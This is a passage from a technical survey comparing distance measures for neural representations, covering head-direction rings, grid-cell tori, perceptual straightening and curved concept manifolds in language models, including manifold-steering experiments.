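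The distance requires an invertible table, and therefore more units than inputs, so it is undefined for line A and arc B, which have two units and five inputs. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) used a Gaussian kernel and a small correction to the matrices, and compared the distance with Procrustes-type measures and with the angle whose cosine is CKA. The CKA angle gave the easiest results to interpret. *Riemannian Distances*, a documentation page for the RSA software package rsatoolbox, describes the Riemannian distance as stable but somewhat slower to compute than the package's other options.

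## Rings, tori and curved paths in brain recordings

Recordings from navigation cells can test distance measures on noisy data because, unlike with most brain recordings, researchers know in advance what shape the responses should have. A head-direction cell fires most when an animal faces one particular way, so the joint activity of many such cells should move around a ring as the animal turns. A researcher can estimate positions on the ring from neural activity alone and compare them with the animal's actual heading, captured on video.

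### The head-direction ring

Straight-line distance reflects only small differences in heading. Suppose many cells have evenly spread preferred directions, and each cell's response is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 degrees. If every activation vector has length 1, the inner product between the vectors for two headings Δ degrees apart is about exp(−Δ²/3600), and the squared Euclidean distance is 2 minus twice this value.

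| Difference in heading | Euclidean distance | Distance along the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 90° | 1.34 | 2.12 |
| 180° | 1.41 | 4.24 |

When two headings are more than about 90 degrees apart, hardly any cell responds to both, so the straight-line distance between their neural responses is almost the same for all such pairs. This is appropriate for judging which headings noise will confuse, but it helps little in ordering headings around the ring.

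In 2019, neuroscientists recovered the ring from recordings of the anterodorsal thalamus, a head-direction area, in mice searching for food. Their method used different distances at different steps:

1. They smoothed each cell's spikes over about a tenth of a second and took the square root of the firing rates to even out the noise.
2. They used Isomap's route lengths, with links to the five nearest neighbours, to place the activation vectors in three dimensions.
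3. They fitted a closed curve with 12 corners, keeping it close to the points in Euclidean distance and penalising excess length.
4. They labelled positions by length along the curve, from 0 to 360 degrees, and gave each activation vector the label of the nearest point on the curve.

To compare these labels with the camera's measurements, they chose only the zero point and the direction in which the labels increased. They did not stretch any part of the curve to improve the match.

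The recovered angle followed the measured heading closely. Tuning curves calculated from the recovered angle captured 71% of the variance of those calculated from the camera data. The recovered angle also predicted the cells' spikes better than the measured heading did, and the difference was significant in two of three mice. In one mouse, it accounted for about 94% of the shared variation between neurons, compared with 75% for the measured heading. A likely reason is that an animal's internal sense of direction sometimes differs from its true heading. However, the researchers made these detailed comparisons in only three of the seven mice they recorded, those with a typical decoding error below 0.5 radians (29 degrees).

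The good match also shows that equal turns of the head move the activity by roughly equal lengths around the ring. A circuit that tracks heading by adding up head movements needs this property. The researchers measured the lengths after Isomap, which could have changed the spacing. But fitting the curve in the full activation space, though it occasionally failed, was slightly more accurate in two of the three mice.

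Principal component analysis projects the data onto the flat directions of greatest variance. The ring bends through many dimensions of activation space, so using this method instead of Isomap often hid it. *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* uses the gap between the number of dimensions a manifold bends through and its intrinsic dimension as a rough measure of how nonlinear it is.

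*Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* also found the ring in published recordings from the anterodorsal thalamus and the postsubiculum, another head-direction area, in mice both awake and in REM sleep. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* also used Isomap on postsubiculum recordings. Tuning curves based on the angle around the resulting ring were equivalent to those based on the animal's real heading.

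In non-REM sleep, the anterodorsal activity formed a cone instead of a ring. Position around the cone still corresponded to a heading, while distance from the tip followed the overall firing rate. If a change in overall drive multiplies every cell's activity by the same factor, an analysis based on cosine similarity would have flattened the cone into a ring and missed the variation in overall firing rate.

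### Persistent homology

Researchers can test for a ring more formally with persistent homology. This method places a ball around every activation vector and grows all the balls at the same rate. As they grow, the balls merge and can enclose holes, which later fill in. Each hole is recorded as a bar running from the ball radius at which it appears to the radius at which it fills. The full set of bars is called a barcode, and long bars suggest real structure. With a hundred inputs along arc B, neighbouring balls merge at a radius of about 0.02 to form a single open arc. At 0.382 the ends of the arc meet and enclose a hole, which fills at 0.764 when the balls reach the arc's centre. A complete circle with the same radius as the arc and the same spacing between points would have a hole from 0.02 to 0.764, so its bar would be about twice as long.

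With only five inputs, this difference almost disappears. The hole in arc B lasts from 0.465 to 0.764, while five inputs evenly spaced around a complete circle would give a hole from 0.449 to 0.764. No reasonable cut-off for bar length could separate the open arc from the ring. Persistent homology also still requires choosing a distance, because the barcode depends on the distances used to grow the balls.

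For the head-direction recordings, the researchers grew the balls in a ten-dimensional Isomap space and found one long-lasting ring in both waking and REM sleep. They noted that the method is very sensitive to outliers, so for the noisiest data they removed the 20% of points with the fewest close neighbours before looking for holes.

### The grid-cell torus

A grid cell fires at many places in a room, arranged in a hexagonal pattern. Grid cells form groups called modules, whose cells have patterns with the same spacing and orientation but different offsets. If a rat moves by one period of the pattern, all the cells in the module return to their earlier activity. The activity therefore repeats in two directions, and joining the opposite sides of one repeating tile produces a torus.

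Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) tested this prediction in three rats in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*. They recorded 7,671 cells and identified six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells each. For each module and condition, they kept the 15,000 moments with the highest average firing rate, put the cells on a common scale and reduced the data to six principal components.

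*Hexagons all the way down* models a grid cell's firing pattern as the sum of three waves across the floor. Describing a position within each wave takes a sine and a cosine, so the three waves need six coordinates. In this ideal case, every vector has the same length because sin² + cos² is always 1 for each wave, so cosine similarity and Euclidean distance rank all pairs of positions identically. The two rankings can differ in real recordings, where the overall strength of the pattern varies.

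Gardner and colleagues used cosine distance to find each point's nearest neighbours. They converted the distance d from point i to a neighbour into a neighbourhood strength,

m = exp(−d/σᵢ),

choosing σᵢ so that the strengths around every point had the same total. They combined the two strengths for each pair, one from each end, and selected 1,200 representative points. After recalculating the strengths for these points, they used the negative logarithm of the strength as the distance for growing the balls.

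As in MKA, this makes the analysis less dependent on how densely the points lie. If all the distances around a point double, σᵢ doubles too and the strengths stay the same. This makes the holes easier to find but discards information about local spacing, much as Lin and Kriegeskorte's thresholds do. Plain Euclidean distance would have kept that information but given sparse regions and outliers more influence on the barcode. The reduction to six components also mattered. Gardner and colleagues tried other numbers of components and concluded that they needed some such reduction to show the torus robustly.

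A torus has one connected piece, two separate circular holes and one enclosed cavity. While the rats explored an open arena, all six modules had exactly four long bars, one for each of these features. Each bar was longer than any in 1,000 control analyses that shifted every cell's spikes in time by a random amount. The torus also remained when the rats were on a wheel-shaped track that distorted the cells' hexagonal patterns.

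Other shapes, such as a sphere with two loops attached, can have the same barcode as a torus. Gardner and colleagues therefore used the two circular holes to assign each moment a pair of angles, and checked whether these angles explained the cells' activity. In five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted the activity better than the rat's position in the arena did. When the rats moved between the arena and the track, the cells' preferred positions on the torus shifted by an average of 32 degrees, compared with 136 degrees for randomly matched cells.

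### What the barcode leaves out

A barcode, like topological RSA, can show that a manifold is a ring or a torus, but not how positions on it are spaced. For head-direction cells, the evidence for even spacing came from measuring length along the fitted curve. For grid cells, Gardner and colleagues needed the rats' positions in the arena to find that the two directions around the torus correspond to directions 60 degrees apart on the floor.

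Even a perfect measurement of distance on the torus would not give distance in the room. Two places exactly one period apart evoke the same activation vector in a single module, so the Euclidean and geodesic distances between their vectors are both zero, and no measure applied to that module alone can recover how far apart the places are. With only one or two cells, the problem is worse, because different places within the same period can also share an activation vector.

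The alignment between the torus and the animal's environment can also change. In *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, head-fixed mice ran on a wheel to move along a virtual track, and their grid cells still produced a two-dimensional torus. Changing the track's contrast or the relation between running and visual movement altered how the torus lined up with the track, and the alignment sometimes shifted even without these changes. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, a 2026 review, describes similar drift and realignment across head-direction and grid systems.

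Whether an analysis finds a torus depends on which cells it includes as well as how many. During slow-wave sleep, Gardner and colleagues found no torus when they analysed all 111 grid cells from one module, but they found one when they used only the 69 that tended to fire in bursts. Another module, with 72 cells, showed no torus in either stage of sleep, perhaps because it had too few cells. Failing to find a torus is therefore weak evidence that the activity has some other shape.

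di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, developed a measure of how closely a dataset resembles a torus. Shifting spikes by about 100 milliseconds had little effect on this measure. They also conclude that rhythmic brain activity plays a key part in making the torus appear, so the torus does not result only from where in the room each cell fires.

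### Measuring how a ring bends

Neither a barcode nor length along a ring describes how the ring bends through activation space. In *Quantifying Extrinsic Curvature in Neural Manifolds*, Acosta, Sanborn and colleagues (2022) developed a way to measure this bending. Intrinsic curvature can't measure it because a ring has none. *Characterizing Neural Manifolds' Properties and Curvatures using Normalizing Flows* could use intrinsic curvature because it fitted manifolds with ten coordinates instead of one.

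Acosta and colleagues first identify the manifold's topology, for example with persistent homology. They then train an autoencoder whose compressed description of the data must lie on a shape with that topology, such as a circle. The decoder is a smooth function from positions on the circle to activation vectors. Its first derivatives give the pullback metric, and its second derivatives show how sharply the manifold bends. For a curve, the curvature at a point is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits best there. It is 0 on line A and 1.31 everywhere on arc B.

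The positions on the compressed circle are partly arbitrary, because the autoencoder can respace them without changing its output. Acosta and colleagues therefore plot curvature, which measures the manifold's extrinsic shape, against geodesic distance along the manifold from a reference point. In other cases, they use the animal's recorded position to label points on the circle.

They tested the method on distorted circles with a known shape, adding noise of up to 12% of the radius. They report errors of between 0.5% and 5%, which did not clearly depend on the number of simulated neurons. These percentages make the method look more accurate than it is, because each is the squared difference between the estimated and true curvatures divided by the sum of their squares. An estimate that was 38% too high everywhere would have an error of 5% on this scale. For distorted spheres, the errors were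 about twice as large.

Acosta and colleagues then simulated an animal on a circular track with three place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular place. The curvature had three shallow peaks, each between two cells' preferred places. The activation vector changes direction as one cell's activity falls and another's rises.

Acosta and colleagues also analysed recordings from the hippocampus of rats on a circular track. With 12 place cells, the curvature had several peaks, and one of the largest was associated with the most active cell. With 40 cells from another animal, it had more peaks. They present this as a check that the results match what neuroscientists would expect, not as a new biological finding. The results also show that curvature is hard to compare between animals, because the shape depends on how many cells the electrodes reach, where those cells fire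 and how strongly. Two rats with the same sense of place could therefore have rings that bend differently.

### Perceptual straightening

Some vision research is about the curvature itself. As a video plays, the brightness values of its pixels trace a path through a space with one axis per pixel. The path is usually very crooked, even when the movement looks simple. In 2019, vision scientists proposed that the visual system straightens such paths. This would make the next moment easier to predict, because the system could continue in the direction of the last step.

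They measured curvature as the angle between successive steps. If rₜ is the vector for frame t and vₜ = rₜ − rₜ₋₁ is the step leading to it, the curvature at that frame is

cₜ = arccos(vₜ·vₜ₊₁ / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖)),

and the curvature of the video is the average over its frames. It is 0 degrees for line A and 75 degrees for arc B. Geodesic distance and metric similarity analysis, which treat the two as identical, would also miss the difference between a crooked path and its straightened version.

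The angle depends on how densely the frames sample the path. Adding a frame halfway between each pair of inputs on arc B cuts the angle from 75 to 37.5 degrees. Curvatures can therefore be compared only between representations of the same frames.

To estimate the path in perception, the researchers tested how well people could tell frames apart. On each trial, a person saw three images in a row, with the middle one identical to either the first or the last, and reported which image differed from the other two. Assuming Gaussian noise, the researchers placed two frames farther apart in perceptual space the more often people answered correctly for that pair. Kriegeskorte and Wei use the same link between Euclidean distance and ease of separation.

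The distances between three frames determine the angle at the middle one. If both steps have length 1 and the curvature is c, the first and third frames are 2cos(c/2) apart. That distance is 2.00 for a curvature of 8 degrees and 1.30 for 99 degrees. Fitting a single best path to all the pairs gave biased curvature estimates with the available data, so the researchers averaged over many plausible paths.

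The study used 12 natural videos of 11 frames each and analysed 35 video-observer pairs. To check for remaining bias, it repeated the analysis on simulated observers whose perceptual paths were as curved as the pixel paths.

| Type of video | Median change in curvature, people | Median change, simulated observers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −23° | +4° |
| Artificial fade from first frame to last | +53° | +29° |
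| Gradual change of contrast | +31° | +21° |

The artificial fades are straight in pixel space but would rarely occur in nature. They became curved in people's perception, so the visual system does not straighten everything. Contrast changes, which resemble fog coming in, are also straight in pixel space but became much less curved. The simulated observers show that the controls were necessary, because curvature can't be negative and errors in estimating a straight path therefore always make it look bent.

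The number of dimensions also affects the measured angles. For one observer, the curvature of a video of a person walking in front of a cyclist fell from 99 degrees in pixel space to 8 degrees in perception. When the researchers projected both paths onto their two main directions, they measured 39 and 4 degrees. The path is still straighter in perception, but the drop is less than half as large.

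### Straightening in neurons and artificial networks

Noise is a greater problem in neural recordings. Suppose the true path is straight, with steps of length s, and each frame's vector has independent noise with a total variance of ν across all neurons. The noise in the middle frame lengthens one step and shortens the next, so it makes successive steps point in opposite directions. With many neurons, the cosine of the measured angle is about

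(s² − ν) / (s² + 2ν).

If each of 100 neurons has noise with a standard deviation one twentieth of the step length s, the total noise variance ν is s²/4. A perfectly straight path then appears to have a curvature of 60 degrees, and pure noise gives 120 degrees. Showing more frames per second makes this bias worse, because the steps get shorter while the noise stays the same.

*Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories* found that populations of neurons in macaque V1, the first visual area of the cortex, tend to straighten the trajectories of natural videos. The study used 20 artificial fades as controls and fitted a model of the neurons' responses, including how they varied and covaried.

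The straightening in V1 was much weaker than in human perception. Nguyen, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested two explanations in *The second visual area straightens natural video trajectories*. The first was that straightening is weaker at the edge of vision, the only place the monkeys had seen the videos. This can't be the main reason, because people showed a median change of −40 degrees at the edge, compared with −59 degrees nearer the centre and −46 degrees at the centre. The second was that straightening builds up over several brain areas. In two awake macaques watching 16 videos, the median change was −2.7 degrees in V1 and −10.5 degrees in V2, the next area. This supports a gradual build-up, though the change in V2 was only about a quarter of that seen in people at the edge of vision.

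Artificial networks can learn to recognise objects without learning to straighten videos. In the 2019 work, a simple model of the retina and V1 straightened natural videos, but AlexNet and several other image classifiers made them more curved. *Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks* (2023) later found straightening in networks trained to withstand small disturbances to their input. Niu, Simoncelli and Savin (2024), in *Learning robust neural representations by straightening natural videos*, made straightness the training objective and propose that it can serve both prediction and recognition.

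Networks that process several frames together can use movement directly. *Straightening of natural videos through local temporal integration* compared image and video networks on more than 1,000 natural videos. In convolutional video networks, which combine nearby frames, straightening emerges in the later layers. Attention across the whole clip seems to disrupt it. *Pixel-level Scene Understanding in One Token* (2026) measured curvature over the first 50 frames of videos and found jagged paths in DINOv2, a widely used image model, and smooth paths in CroBo, a model designed to record what is in a scene and where.

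These comparisons still depend on choices about the data. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) tested networks on only the 12 videos from the human experiment, to compare the networks with measured human perception. It also calculated curvature from each layer's full activations, because reducing them to fewer dimensions first could have changed the curvature.

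## Which distance matches what language models do

Language models contain rings and curves much like those in navigation cells, but they allow a more direct test of distance measures because a researcher can move a model's activation vector to another point and record how the output changes. If the representations of two answers lie on a curve, the researcher can test whether the straight line between them or the path along the curve better matches the model's outputs.

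### Curves for dates, colours and character counts

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plots several of these structures in three dimensions. In Mistral 7B, weekdays and months form rings that weave up and down in the third dimension. They look like simple rings in two dimensions, as Engels and colleagues had plotted them earlier. In GPT-2 small, the years from 1900 to 1999 form an open curve with several bends. In the embeddings of an OpenAI text model, dates and colour names lie on distorted loops, and the colours follow the order of the colour wheel.

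In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar curve for a quantity that text rarely mentions, the number of characters in the current line. Claude 3.5 Haiku has to track this count to place line breaks correctly when it continues text with a fixed line width. The researchers averaged the activation vectors in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six directions account for 95% of their variance. A linear readout also recovers the count well (R² = 0.985), so a successful linear readout doesn't show that the counts lie on a straight line.

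### Why the curves arise

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the calendar and year curves to a regularity in text. After adjusting for word frequency, how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the time between them, so January and March co-occur about as often as June and August.

Their proofs concern word embedding models, which learn one vector per word from these co-occurrences. With enough dimensions, the inner products between the vectors reproduce a normalised table of co-occurrences. In the table for the 12 months, each row is the row above shifted by one place. The main directions of any such table are waves, which come in pairs of equal strength. If t is the time of year as a fraction between 0 and 1, a month has the coordinates

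a₁ cos(2πt), a₁ sin(2πt), a₂ cos(4πt), a₂ sin(4πt), …

The first pair traces a circle, and the later pairs add ripples. In Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of two months falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. The variance aₙ² is then proportional to 1/(1 + (2πnτ)²), where τ is the decay time in years. If τ is half a year, the second pair has 27% of the variance of the first, which is why a plot of the two main directions can show a clean circle while a third direction shows ripples. For years, which don't wrap around, the same kind of calculation gives an open, rippled curve. Karkada and colleagues found both predicted shapes in word embeddings and in the internal representations of a large language model.

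The ring doesn't depend on sentences that mention two months. When Karkada and colleagues deleted all month-month co-occurrences from the table, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a ring in the correct order. (They left out May, which has other meanings.) The use of many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", varies with the season, and the co-occurrences of these words with the months are enough to recover the ring.

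Under this formula, each extra pair of waves lengthens the route around the ring, because the curve ripples more between the same months. With exponential decay, every pair adds almost the same amount to the squared speed along the curve, so the ring's length grows roughly as the square root of the number of pairs. Straight-line distances, however, settle to fixed values as more pairs are added. Equal intervals of time still have equal path lengths, but the total length of the ring depends on how many directions the researcher keeps.

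### How similarity between character counts behaves

The cosine similarity between the vectors for two character counts is high when the counts are close. As the difference between the counts grows, the similarity falls below zero and then becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and attribute it to a shortage of dimensions. With 150 dimensions, each count's vector could be similar to its neighbours and at right angles to all the others. This is impossible in only a few dimensions, and the best compromise makes the similarity rise and fall as the counts move apart.

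A ring with five coordinates shows the effect. Let the coordinates be a constant and two pairs of waves, all with the same average square. The cosine similarity between two positions separated by an angle θ is

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5.

The cosine similarity between two positions on the ring is 1 at 0 degrees apart, 0 at 72 degrees, −0.25 at about 104 degrees and 0.2 at 180 degrees. All the vectors have the same length, so Euclidean distance gives the same ranking. By both measures, the opposite side of the ring is closer than a position 104 degrees away, so neither would be a good estimate of how many characters separate two distant counts.

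However, the model can place line breaks without estimating that number from a single distance. It compares the current count with the line width using attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens affect the current one. A head transforms the vectors for the current token and each earlier token and takes their inner product. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the curve for the current count to line it up with the curve for line widths, with a small offset, so the inner product is largest when the line is nearly full. Ringing also produces weaker matches at other counts, but the next step, a softmax, suppresses them by exaggerating the differences between inner products.

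This is good evidence that straight-line measures describe what the next component computes, since an inner product doesn't follow a path along the curve. It also explains why the curve is useful. If each count were a position on a single axis, a linear transformation could only rescale or shift it, and multiplying it by the line width would give a product that rises steadily, with no peak where the two match. When the counts lie on a curve in more dimensions, the model can rotate the curve and detect a match. A single head produces similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain, but several heads with different offsets can distinguish the two cases.

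The final decision about whether to break the line is closer to linear. The model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular sets of directions with only moderate curvature, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. When this boundary was tested on real text, a randomly chosen line break scored higher than a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time.

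Gurnee and colleagues also edited the model's representation of the character count. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they replaced the average vector for 42 with the average for another count, using only the six main directions. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Removing those directions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

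### From cosine similarity to path length

The line-break results don't show what distance along a curve represents. Modell and colleagues address this by defining distance on the concept itself, independently of the network. They define a feature as a metric space, meaning a set of values with a distance between every pair. If the values are years, the distance might be the number of years between them. If they are dates, it might be the shorter way around the calendar, so 31 December and 1 January are one day apart.

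They make two assumptions. The first is that a continuous, one-to-one map φ sends each value z to an activation vector of length 1. The second is that, for values less than some distance ε apart,

cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d(z, z′)²),

where d is the concept distance and g is a smooth function with a negative slope at zero. Cosine similarity must therefore fall in proportion to the squared concept distance when the distance is small. For larger distances the theorem places no condition on it, so ringing is allowed.

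Under these assumptions, any path through the concept and the matching path through activation space have lengths related by one constant:

length in activation space = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept.

The proof starts from the identity for vectors of length 1, which says that half the squared Euclidean distance is one minus the cosine. Since g(0) = 1, a small step d in the concept gives

½‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = g(0) − g(d²) ≈ −g′(0)d².

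A step of length d in the concept therefore corresponds to a straight step of length about √(−2g′(0)) · d in activation space, with an error at most proportional to d². If we divide a path of length L in the concept into n equal steps, the errors add up to at most a constant times L²/n, which goes to zero as n grows, while the sums of the steps approach the lengths of the two paths. Every path on the manifold is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding path in the concept. Shortest paths in the concept then correspond to shortest paths on the manifold, so the concept and the manifold are isometric up to scale.

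Arc B satisfies both assumptions once its vectors are rescaled to length 1. The cosine between two inputs is cos(s/R), where s is the distance between them along the arc and R is 0.764. For small s this is about 1 − s²/(2R²), so g′(0) is −1/(2R²) and the constant is 1/R, or 1.309. The rescaled arc is 5.24 long, 1.309 times the original length of 4. Line A fails the first assumption because the same rescaling puts inputs 1 to 4 at the same point.

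The theorem relies mostly on the second assumption, which requires the same function g everywhere. Equal small steps in the concept must therefore already produce equal small steps in activation space. The theorem extends this local agreement to long paths, but gives no reason why a trained model should have it. The exponential pattern in word co-occurrences would violate the assumption if it held at arbitrarily short intervals, because similarity would then fall in proportion to distance rather than to its square. Keeping only a finite number of waves avoids this problem.

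### Testing years and dates

Modell and colleagues isolated the part of each GPT-2 activation vector that represents the year, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks vectors into combinations of learned directions. They estimated path lengths with a neighbour graph, as Isomap does. The years were in almost perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99 between year and position.

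Recent years were farther apart than early ones, so path length didn't increase linearly with the number of years. Modell and colleagues then tried placing each year at log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The correlation between path length and distance on this scale was 0.99.

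For dates in the OpenAI embeddings, path length had a correlation of 0.97 with distance around the calendar. Cosine similarity was inconsistent with calendar distance for dates far apart, so path length was the better measure for them. The match was weaker for colours.

The 0.99 for years is less impressive than it looks, because Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale after seeing that the even scale failed. Some scale always fits a one-dimensional curve, since a researcher can label each point with its distance along the curve from one end, and path lengths will match the labels perfectly. A good fit is informative only if the scale is simple or fixed in advance. The logarithmic scale is simple, and the model's release date gives it a natural reference point, but testing it on models with different release dates would be more convincing.

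The path lengths also depended on choices about the data. For the OpenAI embeddings, Modell and colleagues had to project the vectors onto the first few main directions before simple distances fitted. They doubt the discarded directions were just noise, because those often had clear structure too. They also report that neighbour graphs often needed pruning by hand to remove short circuits, and a researcher who knows the expected answer could easily remove the links that don't fit it. Like cosine similarities, these lengths may be partly arbitrary.

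### Fixing the candidates in advance

In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) reduce the problem of choosing a scale afterwards. They start with seven candidate distances, including ones based on a line, a logarithmic line, a circle and separate clusters. For each candidate, they find the linear projection in which Euclidean distances between activation vectors best match the candidate distances. They then measure the mismatch on held-out examples.

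In tests with short stories about people and dates, the models' representations of the same kind of dates fitted a circle best when the question was about which event came first, and clusters best when it was about seasons. Adding noise to the directions the method found harmed the models' answers, while equal noise in random directions had a negligible effect. There may therefore be no single correct distance between two dates, even within one model.

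This method doesn't favour path length over Euclidean distance. Its circular candidate uses the length of the chord between two dates, and it makes the comparison in Euclidean space after a projection. A good fit shows that a linear readout can extract the candidate arrangement, but not that the full activation vectors have it. Different candidates often had close scores, so Tiblias and colleagues used repeated cross-validation and statistical tests to distinguish them.

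In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) looks for functions of a concept that a linear readout can predict, then finds the direction in activation space that goes with each function. Together, these directions and functions describe a curve or surface, without the need for a neighbour graph. Modell applied the method to Llama 2 7B's representations of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The resulting curve made the release decades approximately linearly separable, which a single direction for the year would not do. The curve's bends therefore let later layers read more functions of the year through weighted sums.

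Modell then added vectors from different points on this curve to the model's activations. The model became more likely to complete a sentence about a work's release date with a year near the chosen one. Adding the vectors at layers 8 and 14 had the strongest effect, and adding them from layer 20 onwards had none. This shows that points on the curve affect the output, but it doesn't show that distances along the curve matter.

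### Matching paths in activations and outputs

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested distance along the curve more directly. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, or how old someone is who is five years older than a seven-year-old. They averaged the layer 28 activation vectors over all questions with the same correct answer, then reduced these averages to 64 dimensions and fitted a smooth curve through them.

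They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a set of probabilities for the possible answers, plus one for everything else. To measure the distance between two outputs p and q, they used the Hellinger distance,

√(½ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²),

which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with no answers in common. When the model confuses an answer only with its neighbours, all distant answers are about 1 apart. The straight-line distance between outputs therefore levels off, as it did for head-direction cells, while the length of the path through intermediate answers keeps growing.

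The first two columns of the table show how strongly distances in activation space correlated with path lengths on the output curve. The last two show how far the outputs deviated from that curve in the steering experiment described below.

| Task | Correlation, path along activation curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure, curved path | Departure, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
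| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves are approximately isometric up to scale, and that Euclidean distance doesn't match the geometry of the outputs. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the correlations alone, because they compare straight-line distance in activations with path length in outputs. Such a correlation can be low simply because both curves bend. If the outputs formed an exact copy of arc B, path lengths on the two arcs would correlate at 1, and so would straight-line distances, but straight-line distances on one arc would correlate at only 0.22 with path lengths on the other.

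### How much agreement the fitting builds in

The correlations of 0.999 for letters and ages are also partly due to the method. Both curves pass exactly through the averages, and Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order for these two tasks. The path from age 20 to age 60 is therefore a sum of 40 steps in both spaces, and the path from 20 to 30 is a sum of 10. Because longer paths contain more steps in both spaces, path lengths tend to correlate even if the individual steps don't match.

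Suppose two curves each have 91 points in order, as in the ages task, and the gaps between neighbours vary independently on the two curves, with a standard deviation of half their average. Using the variances of the summed gaps, we can calculate an expected correlation of about 0.99 between the two curves' path lengths across all pairs of points, even though the gaps are unrelated. A correlation of 0.999 suggests that the gaps are fairly even or agree to some extent, but it is much weaker evidence of an isometry than it appears. Correlating the lengths of the individual gaps would be a better test.

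Wurgaft and colleagues guarded against a related problem by adding points between averages in some tasks and excluding pairs of points that lay on the same path between two averages. This doesn't remove the shared order. For weekdays and months, though, they took positions around the ring from the activations rather than the labels, so the circular order is a real finding. Their procedure also doesn't guarantee a near-perfect match, since the result for months was 0.89.

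The researchers obtained similar results in two other settings. In one, the model read long random walks over words that they had assigned to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid. Path lengths on the activation and output surfaces correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. In the other, they trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. The curve of car positions folds back on itself, so positions at opposite ends have similar activations. The correlation was 0.99 for path lengths but only 0.06 for straight-line distances. But they calculated these "output" probabilities from the distances between an activation vector and the average vector for each position. Both curves therefore came from the same activations, so their agreement is weak evidence about the network's actual predictions.

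### Steering along each path

The interventions depend less on these correlations. For each pair of answers, Wurgaft and colleagues chose 50 points along the fitted curve and 50 along the straight line. They replaced the model's activation at layer 28 with each point in turn, ran the remaining layers, and averaged the outputs over 16 questions.

On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, it tended to jump between answers that aren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens had more probability than any single valid answer. Wurgaft and colleagues also added up how far the outputs strayed from the output curve along each path, and the total was on average 2.8 times as large for straight paths.

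The orderly sequence on the curved path is also partly a result of how the path was constructed. It passes through the average activation for Tuesday on its way from Monday to Wednesday, so we'd expect the model to output "Tuesday" there if averages work as replacements at all. The experiment shows that they do, that the points between them also give sensible outputs, and that the straight line takes the model through states with outputs it would rarely produce on its own.

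The two conditions also differed in how much of each question's activation vector they changed. Steering along the curve changed only the 64 main dimensions, while steering along the straight line replaced the whole vector. Some of the strange outputs could therefore come from losing information about the question rather than from leaving the curve. Steering along a straight line within the same 64 dimensions would distinguish these explanations.

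A second experiment reversed the direction of the test. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring them to lie on the activation curve. They then measured how closely the resulting path followed the activation curve, using an R² that is 1 for a perfect match:

| Task | Path found from the outputs | Straight line |
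|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

This is the study's strongest evidence that the bend in the activations matters for the outputs, because the search could have found a different route. The match for ages is far from perfect, but many different activation vectors can give almost the same output, so there is no reason to expect the search to recover the curve exactly.

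These results and the line-break study are about different tasks. An attention head can compare two existing activations with an inner product. Moving a model gradually from one answer to another requires intermediate activations that the model can use, and a path along the curve provides these better than a straight line does.

### Distances between personas

Most concepts lack the obvious order that weekdays and ages have. *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) tested distance measures on about 2,000 personas, such as a conflict-averse pediatrician, given to three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It represented each persona by the model's average activation over 40 questions, minus its average activation without a persona.

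Their outcome measure was how similarly two personas behaved. They asked each persona 150 questions about specific situations, 48 of them multiple-choice. Differences in the choices made up one-third of the behavioural distance, and differences between the written answers, measured by cosine similarity between text embeddings, made up the other two-thirds. They formed 10,000 triplets, each with one reference persona, one that behaved much like it and one that behaved very differently. They scored each distance measure by the share of triplets in which it placed the similar persona closer to the reference, so guessing would score 50%.

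The scores for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Distance between activation vectors | Triplets ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Cosine | 61.5% |
| Euclidean | 62.1% |
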